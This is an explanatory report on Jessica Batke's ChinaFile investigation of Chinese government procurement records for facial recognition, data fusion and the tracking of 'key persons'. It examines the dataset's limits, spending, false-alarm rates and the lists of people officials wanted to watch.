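# Jessica Batke's reporting on facial recognition, data fusion and the tracking of "key persons" in China

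## Batke's investigation and what the purchasing records count

Jessica Batke, a former US State Department analyst, investigated Chinese police surveillance through government purchasing records. Her main work on the subject, "State of Surveillance", came out in October 2020 in ChinaFile, an online magazine of the Asia Society's Center on U.S.-China Relations. She wrote it with Mareike Ohlberg, a specialist in Chinese politics, and Iris Zhang and Shen Lu contributed research. "State of Surveillance" draws on about 76,000 procurement notices, which are public announcements of what government offices want to buy or have bought. Batke and Ohlberg used them to try to work out what Chinese officials hoped to do with facial recognition (software that matches a face on camera to a stored one) and data fusion (joining records from sources such as cameras, phones, hotels and railways to follow one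 person). Officials wanted some of these systems to pick out "key persons", the people Chinese authorities list for special monitoring, from former prisoners and drug users to suspected protesters.

Batke worked in the State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research from 2009 to 2017. She covered Chinese social issues, including in Tibet and Xinjiang, the north-western region where the government has interned Uyghurs on a massive scale. She then spent eight years as a writer and editor at the magazine ChinaFile. In February 2020, before "State of Surveillance", she and Ohlberg used purchasing documents to report in ChinaFile that an American company's DNA analysis equipment had gone to security officials in Xinjiang. According to ChinaFile's biography of her, she is now a fellow at ChinaFile and at the Global Public Policy Institute, a think tank in Berlin, and works mainly on internet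 censorship. Her surveillance dataset therefore stops in May 2020, although ChinaFile later gave some 100,000 procurement documents to The New York Times for an investigation that built on hers.

### The police, the Party and four programmes

China's local police forces, the Public Security Bureaus, answer to the Ministry of Public Security. ChinaFile's *The Surveillance Bureaucracy* explains that a Communist Party body, the Central Political and Legal Affairs Commission, supervises the ministry, and that local commissions supervise the local police in the same way. Party offices also buy cameras themselves. Some of these offices deal with petitioners, people who take a grievance, often against local officials, to a higher authority.

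Much of the surveillance doesn't require cameras. Under grid management, local governments divide towns into small units and pay workers to report on the residents and events in each. A former mayor of Guangzhou estimated in 2016 that a worker assigned 200 families could learn the basic facts about each family in about three months. Batke and Ohlberg regard this as the low-tech foundation for the electronic systems, and it helps explain why officials so often want those systems to detect strangers.

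The Safe Cities surveillance programme began in 2003 under the Ministry of Public Security. Skynet grew out of it two years later and promised 20 million cameras across 16 provinces and cities. Smart Cities followed in 2012 and brought networked sensors into policing. All three covered urban areas. In 2015 nine state and Party bodies issued the policy behind Sharp Eyes, which also covered the countryside and aimed to put every "key public space" under networked video by the end of 2020. The purchasing records don't separate these programmes cleanly. Notices that mention Skynet list much the same equipment as notices that mention Sharp Eyes, and some mention two programmes at once, so a spending total for Sharp Eyes is a total for contracts that carry that label.

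### Building the dataset

Batke and Ohlberg turned to documents because reporting on the ground in China had become difficult, and they did no first-hand reporting there for the project. Their source was the Chinese Government Procurement Network, a website where government offices advertise for bids. Intermediary companies run the bidding for the offices, post the notices and write the annexes. A single purchase can appear on the site several times, as an opening announcement, a correction and finally an awarded bid notice naming the company that won the contract.

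According to its methodology, ChinaFile filtered purchasing notices using two lists of keywords. The first covered surveillance, from hardware ("facial recognition camera") to the names of national programmes. The second covered purchasers, namely Public Security Bureaus, Politics and Law Commissions, petitioning offices, and the local state and Party offices that oversee them. A notice had to contain a keyword from each list, with the purchaser keyword in the field for the purchaser's name. The filter would therefore exclude a notice from a hospital that bought its own cameras and only mentioned the police.

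Batke's investigation collected 76,375 purchasing notices, posted between 29 June 2004 and 19 May 2020. About 7,000 had annexes, a few of them hundreds of pages long. Because many notices never led to a visible contract, the investigation also used a narrower set of 22,061 awarded bids. A program then compared notice titles and purchaser names with an official list of places, down to the village, and another extracted prices where it could.

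Most notices contain little detail. Only several hundred explain at any length why officials wanted the equipment, and the report's case studies come from that small group. The case studies are therefore not a random sample, and may over-represent offices with large plans or offices whose agents wrote long annexes. The report argues that the themes hold more widely, which is plausible because notices from different provinces often repeat the same phrases.

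### Who bought, and for how much

ChinaFile's *Key Takeaways* reports that surveillance notices grew by nearly 1,900 percent, or roughly twentyfold, from 2010 to 2019. This is the investigation's most widely repeated figure, and it covers notices of every kind. Several other findings are based only on awarded bids, which are a better guide to actual purchases. By that measure, authorities in at least 998 counties, a third of all counties in China, bought surveillance equipment in 2019. The phrase "human face" appeared in one awarded bid in 2009, about 350 in 2018 and 470 in 2019.

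The 22,061 awards involved more than 8,500 purchasing agencies, an average of fewer than three awards each over sixteen years. Purchasers with "public security" in their names made up about 65 percent. Another 16 percent or so were general "people's government" offices, and about 6 percent were urban management bureaus, the unarmed street-order force known as *chengguan*. Roughly 10 percent were Party bodies, mostly Political and Legal Affairs Commissions.

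ChinaFile's *Budgeting for Surveillance* reports 14.3 billion renminbi (about $2.1 billion) in purchases that mentioned Sharp Eyes and 8.6 billion renminbi in purchases of facial recognition technology. A facial recognition contract under Sharp Eyes belongs to both totals, so adding them would count some purchases twice. Surveillance contracts pay for software, data platforms and maintenance as well as cameras, so *Artificial Intelligence, Surveillance, and Big Data* (2021) is wrong to describe the larger total as money spent on cameras.

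The Sharp Eyes purchases counted over several years total 14.3 billion renminbi. That equals about 0.4 percent of all government procurement in China in 2018 alone, which came to 3.59 trillion renminbi according to Xinhua's *China's 2018 government procurement up 11.7%* (2019). But the tally is certainly too low, because some notices don't show the cost. Officials in Shawan county, in Xinjiang, listed a budget of zero for a project that a public-private partnership was to fund at an estimated 105.1 million renminbi.

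Batke's investigation also compares surveillance purchases with local budgets in seven places, chosen partly because their price data were fairly complete. The contrast is sharpest between Zhoukou, a city of some 11 million people in Henan province, and Fengtai, a Beijing district of 2 million. Party and government offices in Zhoukou spent 270 million renminbi on surveillance in 2018, nearly as much as the city's education budget and two and a half times its budget for environmental protection. In Fengtai, the total was 127 million renminbi, compared with nearly 2 billion for the district's police and nearly 6 billion for its education commission.

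Fengtai spent about 64 renminbi per resident on surveillance and Zhoukou about 25, although Zhoukou's total was larger. This undercuts one of ChinaFile's explanations for Fengtai's smaller total, that it has fewer people. Education spending comes to around 3,000 renminbi per resident in Fengtai and around 25 in Zhoukou, a gap too wide to reflect schooling alone. Zhoukou's figure probably covers only the city-level bureau, while the counties beneath it pay for most schools. If so, the comparison with education spending makes Zhoukou's surveillance spending look far heavier than it was. ChinaFile calls its explanations "educated guesses", and it could not tell how much of the surveillance spending was already included in the police budgets.

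Camera density is easier to compare. In Shishan, a township in Guangdong province, officials planned 30 cameras for each of its 330.6 square kilometres, or about 9,900 in all, and described this as "30 percent coverage" of key public spaces. Full coverage by their definition meant 100 cameras per square kilometre, or just over 33,000. ChinaFile's *Cameras and Software* compares these targets with the 30,000 government-run cameras that Chicago already had on 600 square kilometres in 2018, or 50 per square kilometre. The stage Shishan was buying for would have given it 60 percent of Chicago's density, and full coverage would have given it twice Chicago's density. Chicago is an outlier in the United States, however. St. Louis had about 2.5 public cameras per square kilometre.

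### How much of the rise is real

Some of the dataset's flaws inflate the totals. One purchase can appear three times or more, and the full set holds about three and a half notices for every award. The authors removed repeats from the awarded bids as well as they could. The keyword *ping'an* also brings in irrelevant notices, because it is half of the Chinese name for Safe Cities but also means "peaceful" and occurs in many place names. For the budget comparisons, the authors replaced it with narrower phrases and kept only notices with a keyword in the title. They left it in the full set to avoid losing relevant notices.

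Other faults lower the totals, more in some provinces than in others. Some provinces post notices diligently and others do not, and officials can delete a notice after it attracts attention. Xinjiang is the clearest example, with only 176 of the 76,375 notices (0.23 percent), even though it has nearly 2 percent of China's population and had the most intrusive surveillance in the country during those years. ChinaFile suspects that officials removed notices after journalists wrote about them. Because a low count may reflect either little buying or a great deal of secrecy, researchers cannot use the dataset to rank provinces by how closely they watch people.

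The headline growth figure is also weak because the number of notices on a website rises both when officials buy more and when they publish more of what they buy. China's Ministry of Finance spent much of the decade pressing them to publish. Its rules on announcing procurement, *政府采购信息公告管理办法* (2004), already required publication, except for state secrets. In July 2015, in *财政部关于做好政府采购信息公开工作的通知* (2015), the ministry told offices to publish every stage of a purchase and to release the tender documents along with the result. It also told provincial procurement sites to forward all local projects above 5 million renminbi to the central site. Two years later, in *财政部关于进一步做好政府采购信息公开工作有关事项的通知* (2017), the ministry admitted that some offices still posted late or incompletely, and it announced outside checks.

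Each of these orders could raise the count of surveillance notices even if governments bought no more cameras. Publishing more stages of each purchase produces more notices, forwarding more notices brings more local purchases onto the central site, and publishing more tender documents adds text in which a keyword can occur. The effect of the 2015 order is also hard to separate from that of Sharp Eyes, because both came in the same year. The Guizhou Provincial Department of Finance's annual website return, *政府网站工作年度报表*, recorded 65,943 procurement items posted on the province's site in 2019. That is not far short of the whole ChinaFile dataset for sixteen years, so even a modest change in what provinces forwarded to the central site could have moved the national figures.

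Surveillance notices fell at the end of 2019 and the start of 2020. Batke and Ohlberg compared this with all notices on the site, found the same dip, and concluded that it probably had little to do with surveillance. They published no such comparison for the rise in surveillance notices. Yearly figures for surveillance notices as a share of all notices would help considerably to show whether the rise was specific to surveillance.

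Without that series, one can only set rough bounds. General growth in government buying explains a little of the rise. The total was 2.11 trillion renminbi in 2015, according to Xinhua's *China's government procurement exceeds 2 trillion yuan in 2015* (2016), and had grown by 70 percent three years later. The counts of "human face" are stronger evidence that purchasing really grew, because they come from awarded bids and so are not inflated by extra announcements and corrections. If better posting explained the entire twentyfold rise in notices, the one award in 2009 would have become about twenty by 2019, but the count was 470. A base of one is too small for an exact ratio, and the technology had barely matured in 2009, but posting habits alone cannot produce a gap of that size. Officials very probably did buy much more surveillance equipment, and facial recognition went from almost nothing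 to a routine purchase. The figure of 1,900 percent combines that growth with the effect of better posting, and nobody has measured how much each contributed.

*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) draws on nearly 3 million contracts from the same ministry's records, covering 2013 to 2019, and finds that police and other security agencies' contracts with facial recognition companies rose steadily. Changes in posting would affect these raw counts too, so the study is less useful as a check on ChinaFile's figures than as an example of how counting rules affect totals. It identified 28,023 such contracts, more than ChinaFile's 22,061 awards for surveillance of every type over a much longer period. Neither total is a number of facial recognition systems. The first is larger because Beraja and colleagues selected contracts by seller, starting from a list of 7,837 companies that includes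 large camera makers such as Hikvision, whereas ChinaFile selected by the words in the notice.

### From notices to cameras

Counting notices is also a poor way to measure the amount of equipment. In 2019 officials in Chongxin county, in Gansu province, sought nearly 400 cameras but listed only five as compatible with facial recognition. The same year the town of Xiqiao, in Guangdong, ordered 300 facial recognition cameras. Each order might count as one notice. Counting only cameras labeled for facial recognition is also unreliable, because police can run the software on footage from any camera with a sharp enough picture. And a new contract may replace or maintain old cameras without adding any.

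National camera totals therefore have to come from other sources. The New York Times' *China’s expanding surveillance state* (2022) cites analysts' estimates that China has more than half of the world's nearly one billion surveillance cameras, but notes that how they were being used had been difficult to gauge. More generally, *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* (2026) distinguishes stated adoption, which procurement records can document, from what government bodies routinely do.

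Press coverage of the report soon overlooked this distinction. ChinaFile wrote that Xiqiao's officials had made at least six purchases since 2006 "with the goal of installing at least 1,400 cameras", including the 300 facial recognition cameras. Four days after publication, McGregor (2020) wrote in *The world’s largest surveillance system is growing—and so is the backlash*, a Fortune article, that officials there "have installed" more than 1,400 video cameras and over 300 facial recognition cameras. This presented the goal as a fact and made the 300 cameras seem additional to the 1,400. An awarded bid establishes that a company won the work, but other evidence is needed to show whether its staff put up the cameras, connected them to the police network and kept them running.

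## What the tenders ask cameras and databases to do

Tenders are notices that invite companies to bid. In the longer ones, officials describe what they want a camera to do, which is often to recognise faces. When a camera films someone walking past, software finds the face in the picture, turns its features into numbers, and compares them with the numbers for every face in a stored library. If the similarity score for any comparison reaches a threshold the operators have chosen, police receive an alert with the name attached to the stored photograph.

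Hom, Grother and Ngan (2025) test such software for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. In *NIST Face in Video Evaluation (FIVE)*, they use a video of one woman, Marcia, to show how much the threshold affects the results. In one part, she scores 4.498 against her own stored photograph, and nobody else in the library scores above 1.616. In another part, her highest score is 3.142, against a photograph of someone called Mary. With a threshold of 4, the software identifies only Marcia, but with a threshold of 3 it also raises a false alarm for Mary.

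### Placing the cameras

The angle of the head, the distance and any blur all affect the score, so a camera's position matters. Xiqiao, the Guangdong town of about 300,000 people, ordered 300 facial recognition cameras in 2019 for what officials called a "portrait perception network". *Xiqiao Township’s Hierarchy of Human Needs*, ChinaFile's translation of part of the plan, shows how officials worked out where to put cameras from what people have to do every day. Four basic needs (clothing, food, housing and transportation) take residents to shops, restaurants, hotels and stations. Five further needs (culture, entertainment, healthcare, finance and travel) take them to libraries, internet cafés, clinics, banks and scenic spots. With cameras at all these places, residents could not go about their ordinary lives without passing some of them.

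The planners then sorted the sites by how people move through them. "Core" points are security checkpoints at places such as bus stations, where people queue and a camera can photograph them one at a time. Officials wanted these cameras to show whether a particular person was still in town. "Key" points are the passages of shopping malls, hotels, hospitals and schools, where crowds move more freely. "Auxiliary" points are pavements, crossings and the entrances to scenic areas. ChinaFile used the list of sites to trace a tourist's likely route up Mount Xiqiao and counted ten chances to photograph her face, the last of them beside the statue of the goddess Guanyin at the summit.

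The core points also include airports, ports and subway stations, which suggests that the planners adapted a template written for large cities. In 2018, officials in neighbouring Shunde described a similar scheme and wrote that national and provincial guidance had helped determine where the cameras went.

Sorting sites this way made technical sense with the software of the time. In the American tests, the best program of 2015 missed 9 percent of the people it should have recognised at an airport boarding gate and 26 percent in a public space. Hom and colleagues report that by 2024 the best programs missed almost nobody at the gate and about 1 percent in the public space. Disorderly crowds are therefore a much smaller obstacle than they were when Xiqiao drew up its plan. But none of the big Chinese camera makers took part in the 2024 tests, and the programs matched the footage from the public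 space against only 4,800 stored faces.

### Blacklists and thresholds

A match leads to an alarm only if the face is on a blacklist, a stored set of faces or identities that police want to be alerted to. Police in Luchuan, a county in Guangxi, wanted a system that could hold up to five blacklists and sound a different type of alarm for each. In July 2019, the Party's Politics and Law Commission in Xiaoshan, a district of Hangzhou, bought a system that could hold 999, each with "its own alarm thresholds". Officers could then accept weak matches for a fugitive they urgently wanted to find and require strong ones for everyone else. The 999 looks like the limit of a three-digit field and doesn't mean that Xiaoshan had anywhere near that many lists.

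Luchuan's police also asked for software to detect "disguising behaviors", among them wearing hats, sunglasses, masks, wigs and fake moustaches. This request is more modest than it sounds, because software can detect a fake moustache without identifying the wearer. An alarm for masks would have been of little use during the pandemic, when masks were common.

A 2017 feasibility study for Shawan county, in Xinjiang, described a planned system that would match faces against up to 300,000 targeted people in 0.8 seconds, and against 500,000 in one second. Darren Byler, a researcher on surveillance in the region, discussed the study in ChinaFile's *‘Because There Were Cameras, I Didn’t Ask Any Questions’* (2020), for which Batke provided research. Shawan has around 200,000 residents, so even the 300,000-person limit exceeded the county's population.

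Technicians in Shawan would be able to set the threshold by hand. The system would also add new pictures of people to its library as it ran. Recent pictures should make later matches easier, but each wrong match could put a stranger's face into someone's file and might cause further wrong matches.

### How many false alarms

A hypothetical example shows what a threshold does to police work. Suppose a town has 300 cameras and each scans 1,000 faces a day, which makes 300,000 scans. Suppose also that 40 of those scans are of people on a blacklist, each scanned once. The false-match rate is the share of scans of unlisted people that wrongly set off an alert. Because nearly everyone is unlisted, the number of false alarms is roughly the total number of scans multiplied by that rate. At a rate of 0.1 percent:

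300,000 × 0.001 = 300 false alarms a day

Raising the threshold reduces this number, but the software then misses more of the people police are looking for. The rates and detections in this table are invented to show the trade-off.

| Threshold | False-match rate | False alarms per day | Listed people found, out of 40 | Share of alerts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.1% | 300 | 38 | 11% |
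| Medium | 0.01% | 30 | 36 | 55% |
| High | 0.001% | 3 | 32 | 91% |

Each day, the low threshold finds six more listed people than the high one and adds 297 false alarms. The false alarms would fall unevenly on the population, because a resident who resembles someone on the list might set off an alert on every trip to work.

Real false-alarm rates can be lower than any in the table. BBC News' *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* reports that London's Metropolitan Police put theirs at 0.0003 percent over more than three million faces, which would mean about one false alarm a day in the hypothetical town. The force's log, *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026), covers four sessions in early January, in which cameras saw about 61,000 faces and produced 33 alerts. Officers recorded none of the alerts as false, but a log of alerts cannot show how many listed people the cameras missed.

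London police were also searching for far fewer people, about 16,800 at those sessions. Each face added to a blacklist might happen to resemble a passer-by, so at a fixed threshold false alarms rise roughly in proportion to the size of the list. A list of 300,000, as in the Shawan design, is about 18 times as long and would give the hypothetical town around 16 false alarms a day instead of one. Police could check 16 a day, but they would probably start to ignore 300. The systems Chinese officials bought in 2017 or 2019 may have produced more false alarms, because they used older software, often with cameras that had a worse view than London's.

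### Joining phones, tickets and bank cards

A face match gives police a name, a place and a time. Data fusion is meant to add where else the person has been, and with whom. China's identity rules make part of this easy. Wang points out in *China's security state sells an AI dream* (2025) that people need their national ID to buy things ranging from SIM cards to stand-up comedy tickets. A computer can match records that carry the same ID number, but a signal from a passing phone doesn't carry one, so police first have to work out whose phone it is.

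WiFi sniffers help them do so. These devices pick up identifying codes from nearby phones, such as the number of the handset or SIM card, and officials sometimes install them beside or just below a camera. The matching can work by elimination. If a known face passes a camera in the same minute as 100 phones pass the sniffer, any of those phones could belong to that person. If the same face later passes a second camera and sniffer across town, probably only one or two of the 100 phones will have made the same trip. The method works less well for people who travel together.

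ChinaFile found requests for sniffers in Guangdong, Guangxi, Shaanxi, Gansu, Fujian, Beijing and elsewhere. Besides locations, some officials in Fujian wanted account details from WeChat, QQ and the shopping site Taobao, and some in Guangxi and Guangdong wanted browsing histories. ChinaFile judged this feasible on some phones, because many Chinese apps and browsers used weak encryption or none.

Police in Xiangfang, a district of the north-eastern city of Harbin, planned in 2017 to bring several kinds of records together. Their tender divided the software into modules, four of which linked records about people:

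- Key person control would combine a person's phone information, railway tickets and hotel stays.
- Fund analysis would use bank card numbers and transactions to reconstruct who paid whom, including across borders.
- Orbit analysis would map a person's daily travel, so that police could "spot any abnormalities and intervene in advance".
- Multivariate analysis would look for links among several people, vehicles or cases, such as a shared hotel, internet café or flight.

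A fifth module was to predict who might turn to terrorism. The multivariate module has a problem similar to false alarms, because most people who share a flight are strangers. A plane with 150 passengers contains 11,175 possible pairs (150 × 149 ÷ 2), and only a few of them will know each other. One shared flight is almost no evidence of a connection, so the software would have to look for pairs that recur. ChinaFile's account of the tender doesn't give the number of coincidences that Xiangfang's police would have treated as a link.

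More recent systems are built on the same idea. Wang reports that a state-owned company won a $2 million contract in 2024 to help the city of Dongguan build profiles of phone users from their movements, deliveries and contact lists. Zheng (2026), in *New Chinese surveillance leaves foreigners nowhere to hide*, describes a demonstration system for Zhangjiakou police that a security researcher found unprotected on the web. It contained real data, including train carriage and seat numbers and face photographs from the gates of ski resorts, and the software drew graphs of who had appeared with whom on camera. Xiangfang's police had asked for a similar system nearly a decade earlier, and the demonstration is good evidence that Chinese suppliers can now build one.

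### Shawan's design

Police have to bring records to one place before they can join them, and much of the Shawan plan deals with this step. In 2017 the county had 484 cameras, which fed into separate systems. The planners wanted 4,791 networked high-definition cameras, about one for every 42 residents. Only 70 would be facial recognition units, most of them at mosques. The rest would cover stations, streets and roads, with a checkpoint every 3 kilometres along highways in the main urban areas and every 15 kilometres in the countryside. Some of these cameras would watch every way in and out of the county, forming what the planners called a closed "circle".

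Footage would move through platforms at the village or township, county and prefecture levels. It would travel over the public internet, a private video network and the police's own intranet. A "societal resource integration platform" would add cameras from hotels, internet cafés, petrol stations, schools, hospitals and shops. The planners had faulted shops, residential compounds and other government offices for installing too few cameras.

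ChinaFile also found requests for similar private-camera platforms outside Xinjiang, from Shandong, Fujian, Heilongjiang, Shanxi and Beijing. These platforms give police a permanent feed, so they can watch a hotel lobby without asking anyone. American police also use private cameras, but they mostly ask for the footage after a crime, according to Charles Rollet, a reporter at the surveillance trade publication IPVM.

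### A patchwork of systems

Plans like Shawan's existed because more than 8,500 agencies had bought equipment separately and connected little of it. The Ministry of Public Security and its branches also ran at least six separate police databases, including one for fugitives and another for migrants. In 2020 no single database held all the country's surveillance data, and ChinaFile wrote that even the most sophisticated tracking system might "go blind" when its target crossed a county line.

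Officials acknowledged this problem in the 2015 Sharp Eyes policy, which cited "unstandardized networking and sharing". The number of awarded bids mentioning shared video or shared platforms then rose every year through 2019, although better posting of notices may account for part of that rise. In Gansu, police wanted officers at province, city and county level to see the same information. Officials in Shishan, the Guangdong township with the 9,900 planned cameras, were working on a single log-in for several databases.

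Beijing's project was far larger. In 2019 the city wanted a platform to share footage from some 200,000 cameras under different government departments, with room for a million. It would keep footage for at least 30 days. Thirty days of continuous recording from 200,000 cameras would come to more than 16,000 years of video. People could watch only a tiny part of it, so the usefulness of such a platform depends on its search software.

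Experts disagreed about how much the fragmentation mattered. Rollet called media portraits of an Orwellian China in 2020 "inaccurate and silly", though he thought they could come true later. Samantha Hoffman, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, told colleagues who saw only chaos that these projects would take many years or decades, and that suppliers were already agreeing on common technical standards. The two views are compatible, and later reporting has shown the steady progress Hoffman expected.

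### What changed after 2020

Qian, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *Four Takeaways From a Times Investigation Into China’s Expanding Surveillance State*, present more than a year of work at The New York Times on about 100,000 documents supplied by ChinaFile. They found that police in a number of other tenders reasoned as Xiqiao did and wanted cameras where people eat, shop, travel and relax. They also found phone trackers in use in all 31 of mainland China's provinces and regions, a much more complete finding than ChinaFile's list of places that had asked for sniffers. Police in one Fujian tender estimated that they had 2.5 billion face images stored at any time. If that covers the whole province, it is about 60 for each of its roughly 41 million people.

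The Times investigation also covered biological data. Police in Zhongshan wanted recorders that could pick up sound at least 300 feet from a camera, so that software could add voice prints to a database. At least 25 provinces and regions had built databases of male DNA, which can identify a man's relatives through the paternal line. Reporters also obtained an internal presentation from Megvii, a large surveillance contractor, for software that displays a person's movements, clothing, vehicles, phone and social connections together. They found that police already used the software. Megvii told the paper that it was "not about monitoring any particular group or individual".

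The reporters sometimes checked a tender against the place it described. Police in Fuzhou had wanted a facial recognition camera in the lobby of a Days Inn, but the front desk manager said the hotel's camera had no facial recognition and sent no video to the police. In another tender, the Ministry of Public Security listed the lack of centralised data among the biggest problems with video surveillance.

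Some of that has since changed. In *China's AI-Powered Surveillance State*, Weber (2025) reports that data is now shared across provincial borders, first between Beijing, Tianjin and Hebei and then between Jiangsu, Shanghai and Zhejiang. These regions have some 283 million people, and Weber concludes that the Party can monitor a fifth of the population through "a single pair of screens". He probably overstates this, since by his own account police software often doesn't work with other systems in the same city, and information from Tibet still passes through layers of officials. Data sharing is no longer confined to single counties in the richest parts of the country, but China still has no single national system.

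Until recently, police needed a picture of someone before the software could retrieve footage of them. With Hikvision's latest products, they can type a description such as "a woman wearing a red hat", and the software finds the video. Olcott (2026) learned this from company executives for a Financial Times investigation, *China overhauls world's biggest surveillance network with advanced AI*, and found a dozen tenders in which local governments were buying this newer equipment. Because police no longer need a photograph or a name, they can search for people who aren't on any blacklist. Searching by description also makes a store of footage like Beijing's far more useful.

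Newer cameras can also analyse video themselves instead of sending it to a data centre, which speeds up alerts. Suppliers train them to warn of crowds, erratic driving, unauthorised entry and people who linger near bridges and may be suicidal. Officials had wanted such warnings for years, and in Zhejiang and Guangxi they had asked for cameras that would react to abnormal noises or a person pacing back and forth, according to ChinaFile. The software is much better now, but even an accurate detector may raise mostly false alarms, because far more people stop on a bridge to look at the water than to jump.

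Money limits how fast the new equipment spreads. The tenders Olcott reviewed had budgets of roughly 1 million to 10 million renminbi per district, while analysts put the cost of the first generation of cameras at 300 billion renminbi nationally. In the Sichuan town of Yaodu, officials set aside 900,000 renminbi for 175 cameras that detect abnormal behaviour, or about 5,100 renminbi each. Because new models can cost up to three times as much as old ones, some authorities keep their cameras and replace only the servers between the cameras and the data centre. Counting cameras would not reveal these upgrades.

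## Whom the systems are meant to find

Officials give tracking systems lists of people to find, and these lists go well beyond wanted criminals. The usual terms for the people on them are "key persons" and "key populations". In her book *Welfare for Autocrats*, which ChinaFile quotes, the political scientist Jennifer Pan describes them as "would-be protesters and would-be dissidents" whom the regime wants to round up or at least monitor. The regime suspects that they will damage political, social or economic stability. Because officials list people for what they might do, a completed prison sentence, an illness or a complaint can be grounds for inclusion.

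### Three lists

Three of the purchasing documents specify whom local officials wanted the systems to find. The table sorts their entries by the likely reason for including them.

| Place | Past offences and drug use | Political risk | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| A city in Gansu, 2019 | People released from prison or serving sentences in the community; drug addicts | Key petitioners; people who threaten social stability | People with serious mental disorders; "key youths" |
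| A city district in Guangxi, 2019 | People released from prison or serving sentences in the community; drug users | None named | Elderly and disabled people; veterans and their families; families on welfare; women of childbearing age |
| Shawan county, Xinjiang, 2017 | Fugitives; people with a substantial criminal record; people with a history of drug use, theft or gambling | People with a history of "terrorism" | "Mentally ill troublemakers"; people from "special" areas or in "special" jobs; the long-term unemployed |

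The Guangxi district classed only former prisoners, people serving community sentences and drug users as "key populations". It listed the elderly, disabled people, veterans and welfare families as needing "special care", and put women of childbearing age in a separate group, perhaps because China still limited most couples to two children. All these groups were listed for "service and management". Shawan's planners divided people into "key", "high risk" and "sensitive" groups, and counted the long-term unemployed as sensitive.

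National rules are narrower than local practice. Emile Dirks, who researches police surveillance in China, compared the two in *"Key Individuals Management" and the Roots of China's Anti-Muslim Surveillance System* (China Brief, 2019). The Ministry of Public Security's 2007 guidelines name 20 kinds of people, all either potential threats to national security or serious criminal offenders. They also cover people in disputes that could turn dangerous, people released from prison or labour camps, and drug users. Dirks read more than 70 local notices from 26 of China's 34 regions and found that they often listed migrants, petitioners and people with mental illnesses, whom the guidelines don't mention.

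Priorities also change with place and time. Dirks and Cook (2019), in *China's Surveillance State Has Tens of Millions of New Targets*, report that Christians received more attention in Zhejiang and Falun Gong practitioners in the far north-east. From 2017, officials across China worried about military veterans petitioning for better treatment. The official vocabulary has also kept growing. Tatlow and Feng (2026), in *How China surveils the "Five Poisons"*, report that one phrase in circulation is "11 types and 59 kinds of key persons", although the kinds may be counted differently from those in the 2007 guidelines.

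The New York Times' 'An Invisible Cage' (2022) found blacklists of key persons in more than a hundred purchasing documents. Other systems targeted migrant workers, ethnic minorities, foreigners, people with HIV, and teenagers who were neither in school nor working. The article is only partly independent of Batke's investigation, because ChinaFile supplied many of the documents. The surveillance publication IPVM supplied the set from Tianjin, and the reporters also used police research papers, company patents and internal presentations. Experts told the paper that people rarely come off a list once police have entered them in a database, and there is often no procedure for telling them they are listed.

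### When services, crime and politics share a system

A local office can use a list of elderly residents to decide whom to visit in a heatwave. Police use a list of fugitives to make arrests, and a name can come off once they find the person. Political lists have no similar point at which a name comes off, because a petitioner cannot prove that she will never petition again.

If one system holds all three kinds of list, information that someone gave to get help becomes available to the people deciding whether she is a threat. The clearest example is Hikvision software that Tianjin police bought in 2022, which scores petitioners on how likely they are to travel to Beijing. The score draws on their relationships, past trips and personal situation, and officers can record a temperament such as "paranoid" or "short tempered". The New York Times quotes an instruction to raise the risk level of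 people who "have low social status or went through a major tragedy". Many petitioners complain because officials mishandled a tragedy, so the tragedy behind their complaint would also raise their risk level.

Health information can also make someone a target of surveillance. When police in Zhouning, a rural county in Fujian, bought 439 cameras in 2018, they listed the coordinates for each one. Nine of the cameras were for the homes of people with mental illnesses.

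Welfare can become a means of watching people. Jennifer Pan studied Dibao, China's main assistance programme for the poor, and uses "seepage" to describe how the drive to prevent dissent changes who receives it, according to the USC US-China Institute's *Jennifer Pan on China's Welfare Program for the Urban Poor*. In her chapter *Repressing with Social Assistance*, she argues that giving Dibao to people the government already distrusts creates more contact with officials and makes recipients dependent on them. This may not reduce protest among these groups on average. Veterans are in a similar position, since the Guangxi district listed them for special care while police elsewhere were watching them as petitioners.

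Newer city platforms combine these functions on a much larger scale. *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, describes the "City Brain" in Shanghai's Pudong district. It tracks 150 indicators, from emergency calls to waste disposal violations, and press reports in 2021 said it was connected to at least 290,000 cameras. A Shanghai newspaper described it as an upgrade of an earlier "Public Security Brain". In 2023 one town in the district wanted software for its part of the network that could spot illegally parked cars and raise an alarm when crowds gathered. The same software could therefore help with routine parking enforcement and alert officials to a protest.

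The system that Xiaoshan bought has 999 separate blacklists, which would let police use different settings for a missing pensioner and a suspected protester. Some tenders also require a "red list" of people whom the software must ignore, and one from Guangdong reserves this list for government officials.

### How unlisted people come to notice

Officials also want to find people whom nobody has listed yet, and many start by looking for outsiders. ChinaFile found dozens of notices in which officials sought cameras that detect when a car enters a city, county or town for the first time. In 2016, officials in a district of Jinan wanted the system to text police whenever this happened. Shishan's officials argued in 2019 that first-time vehicles are "relatively suspicious" in some cases, because fleeing suspects use fake plates. That may be true of a few cars, but the alerts would also flag tourists,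 delivery drivers and visiting relatives.

Authorities pay more lasting attention to migrants. Chinese officials call people who live somewhere other than their registered home the "floating population", and many localities keep a database of where they stay. Longjiang, a township near Xiqiao, sought portable ID card readers in 2016 to improve its registration rate. Shanghai's authorities used software to detect unusually high water and electricity use, which The New York Times interpreted as a way to find migrants sharing crowded flats.

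Two counties in Gansu went further and wanted a daily score for every person their cameras captured. Points would depend on signs such as a "first entry" into an area, an appearance in a "high-risk zone", or having "only entered but did not exit". Someone who came for a month to look after a sick parent could meet the first and last criteria. The two counties used identical language, so they probably copied a supplier's text or a common template. The criteria may therefore reflect what a company could sell as much as what local police had learned about crime.

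### Predicting who is dangerous

In a 2017 tender, Xiangfang's police sought a prediction module that would learn from existing files on "terrorism and violence" and then "classify and make predictions about all people". A program trained this way identifies warning signs by finding features that people in the files share, such as travel habits or contacts. It then gives other people higher scores the more closely they resemble the people in the files.

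False alarms are an even bigger problem in predicting attacks than in matching faces, because attacks are so rare. If ten people in a district of a million will commit an attack, a program that finds nine of them and wrongly flags only 1 percent of everyone else would produce nine correct warnings and about 10,000 wrong ones.

Another problem is that the case files record whom police investigated, not necessarily who committed crimes. Suppose two neighbourhoods have the same number of offenders, but police search one three times as often and catch 30 people there and ten in the other. A program trained on these files will rate the first neighbourhood three times as dangerous. If police respond by searching it even more, the next year's files will appear to confirm the rating.

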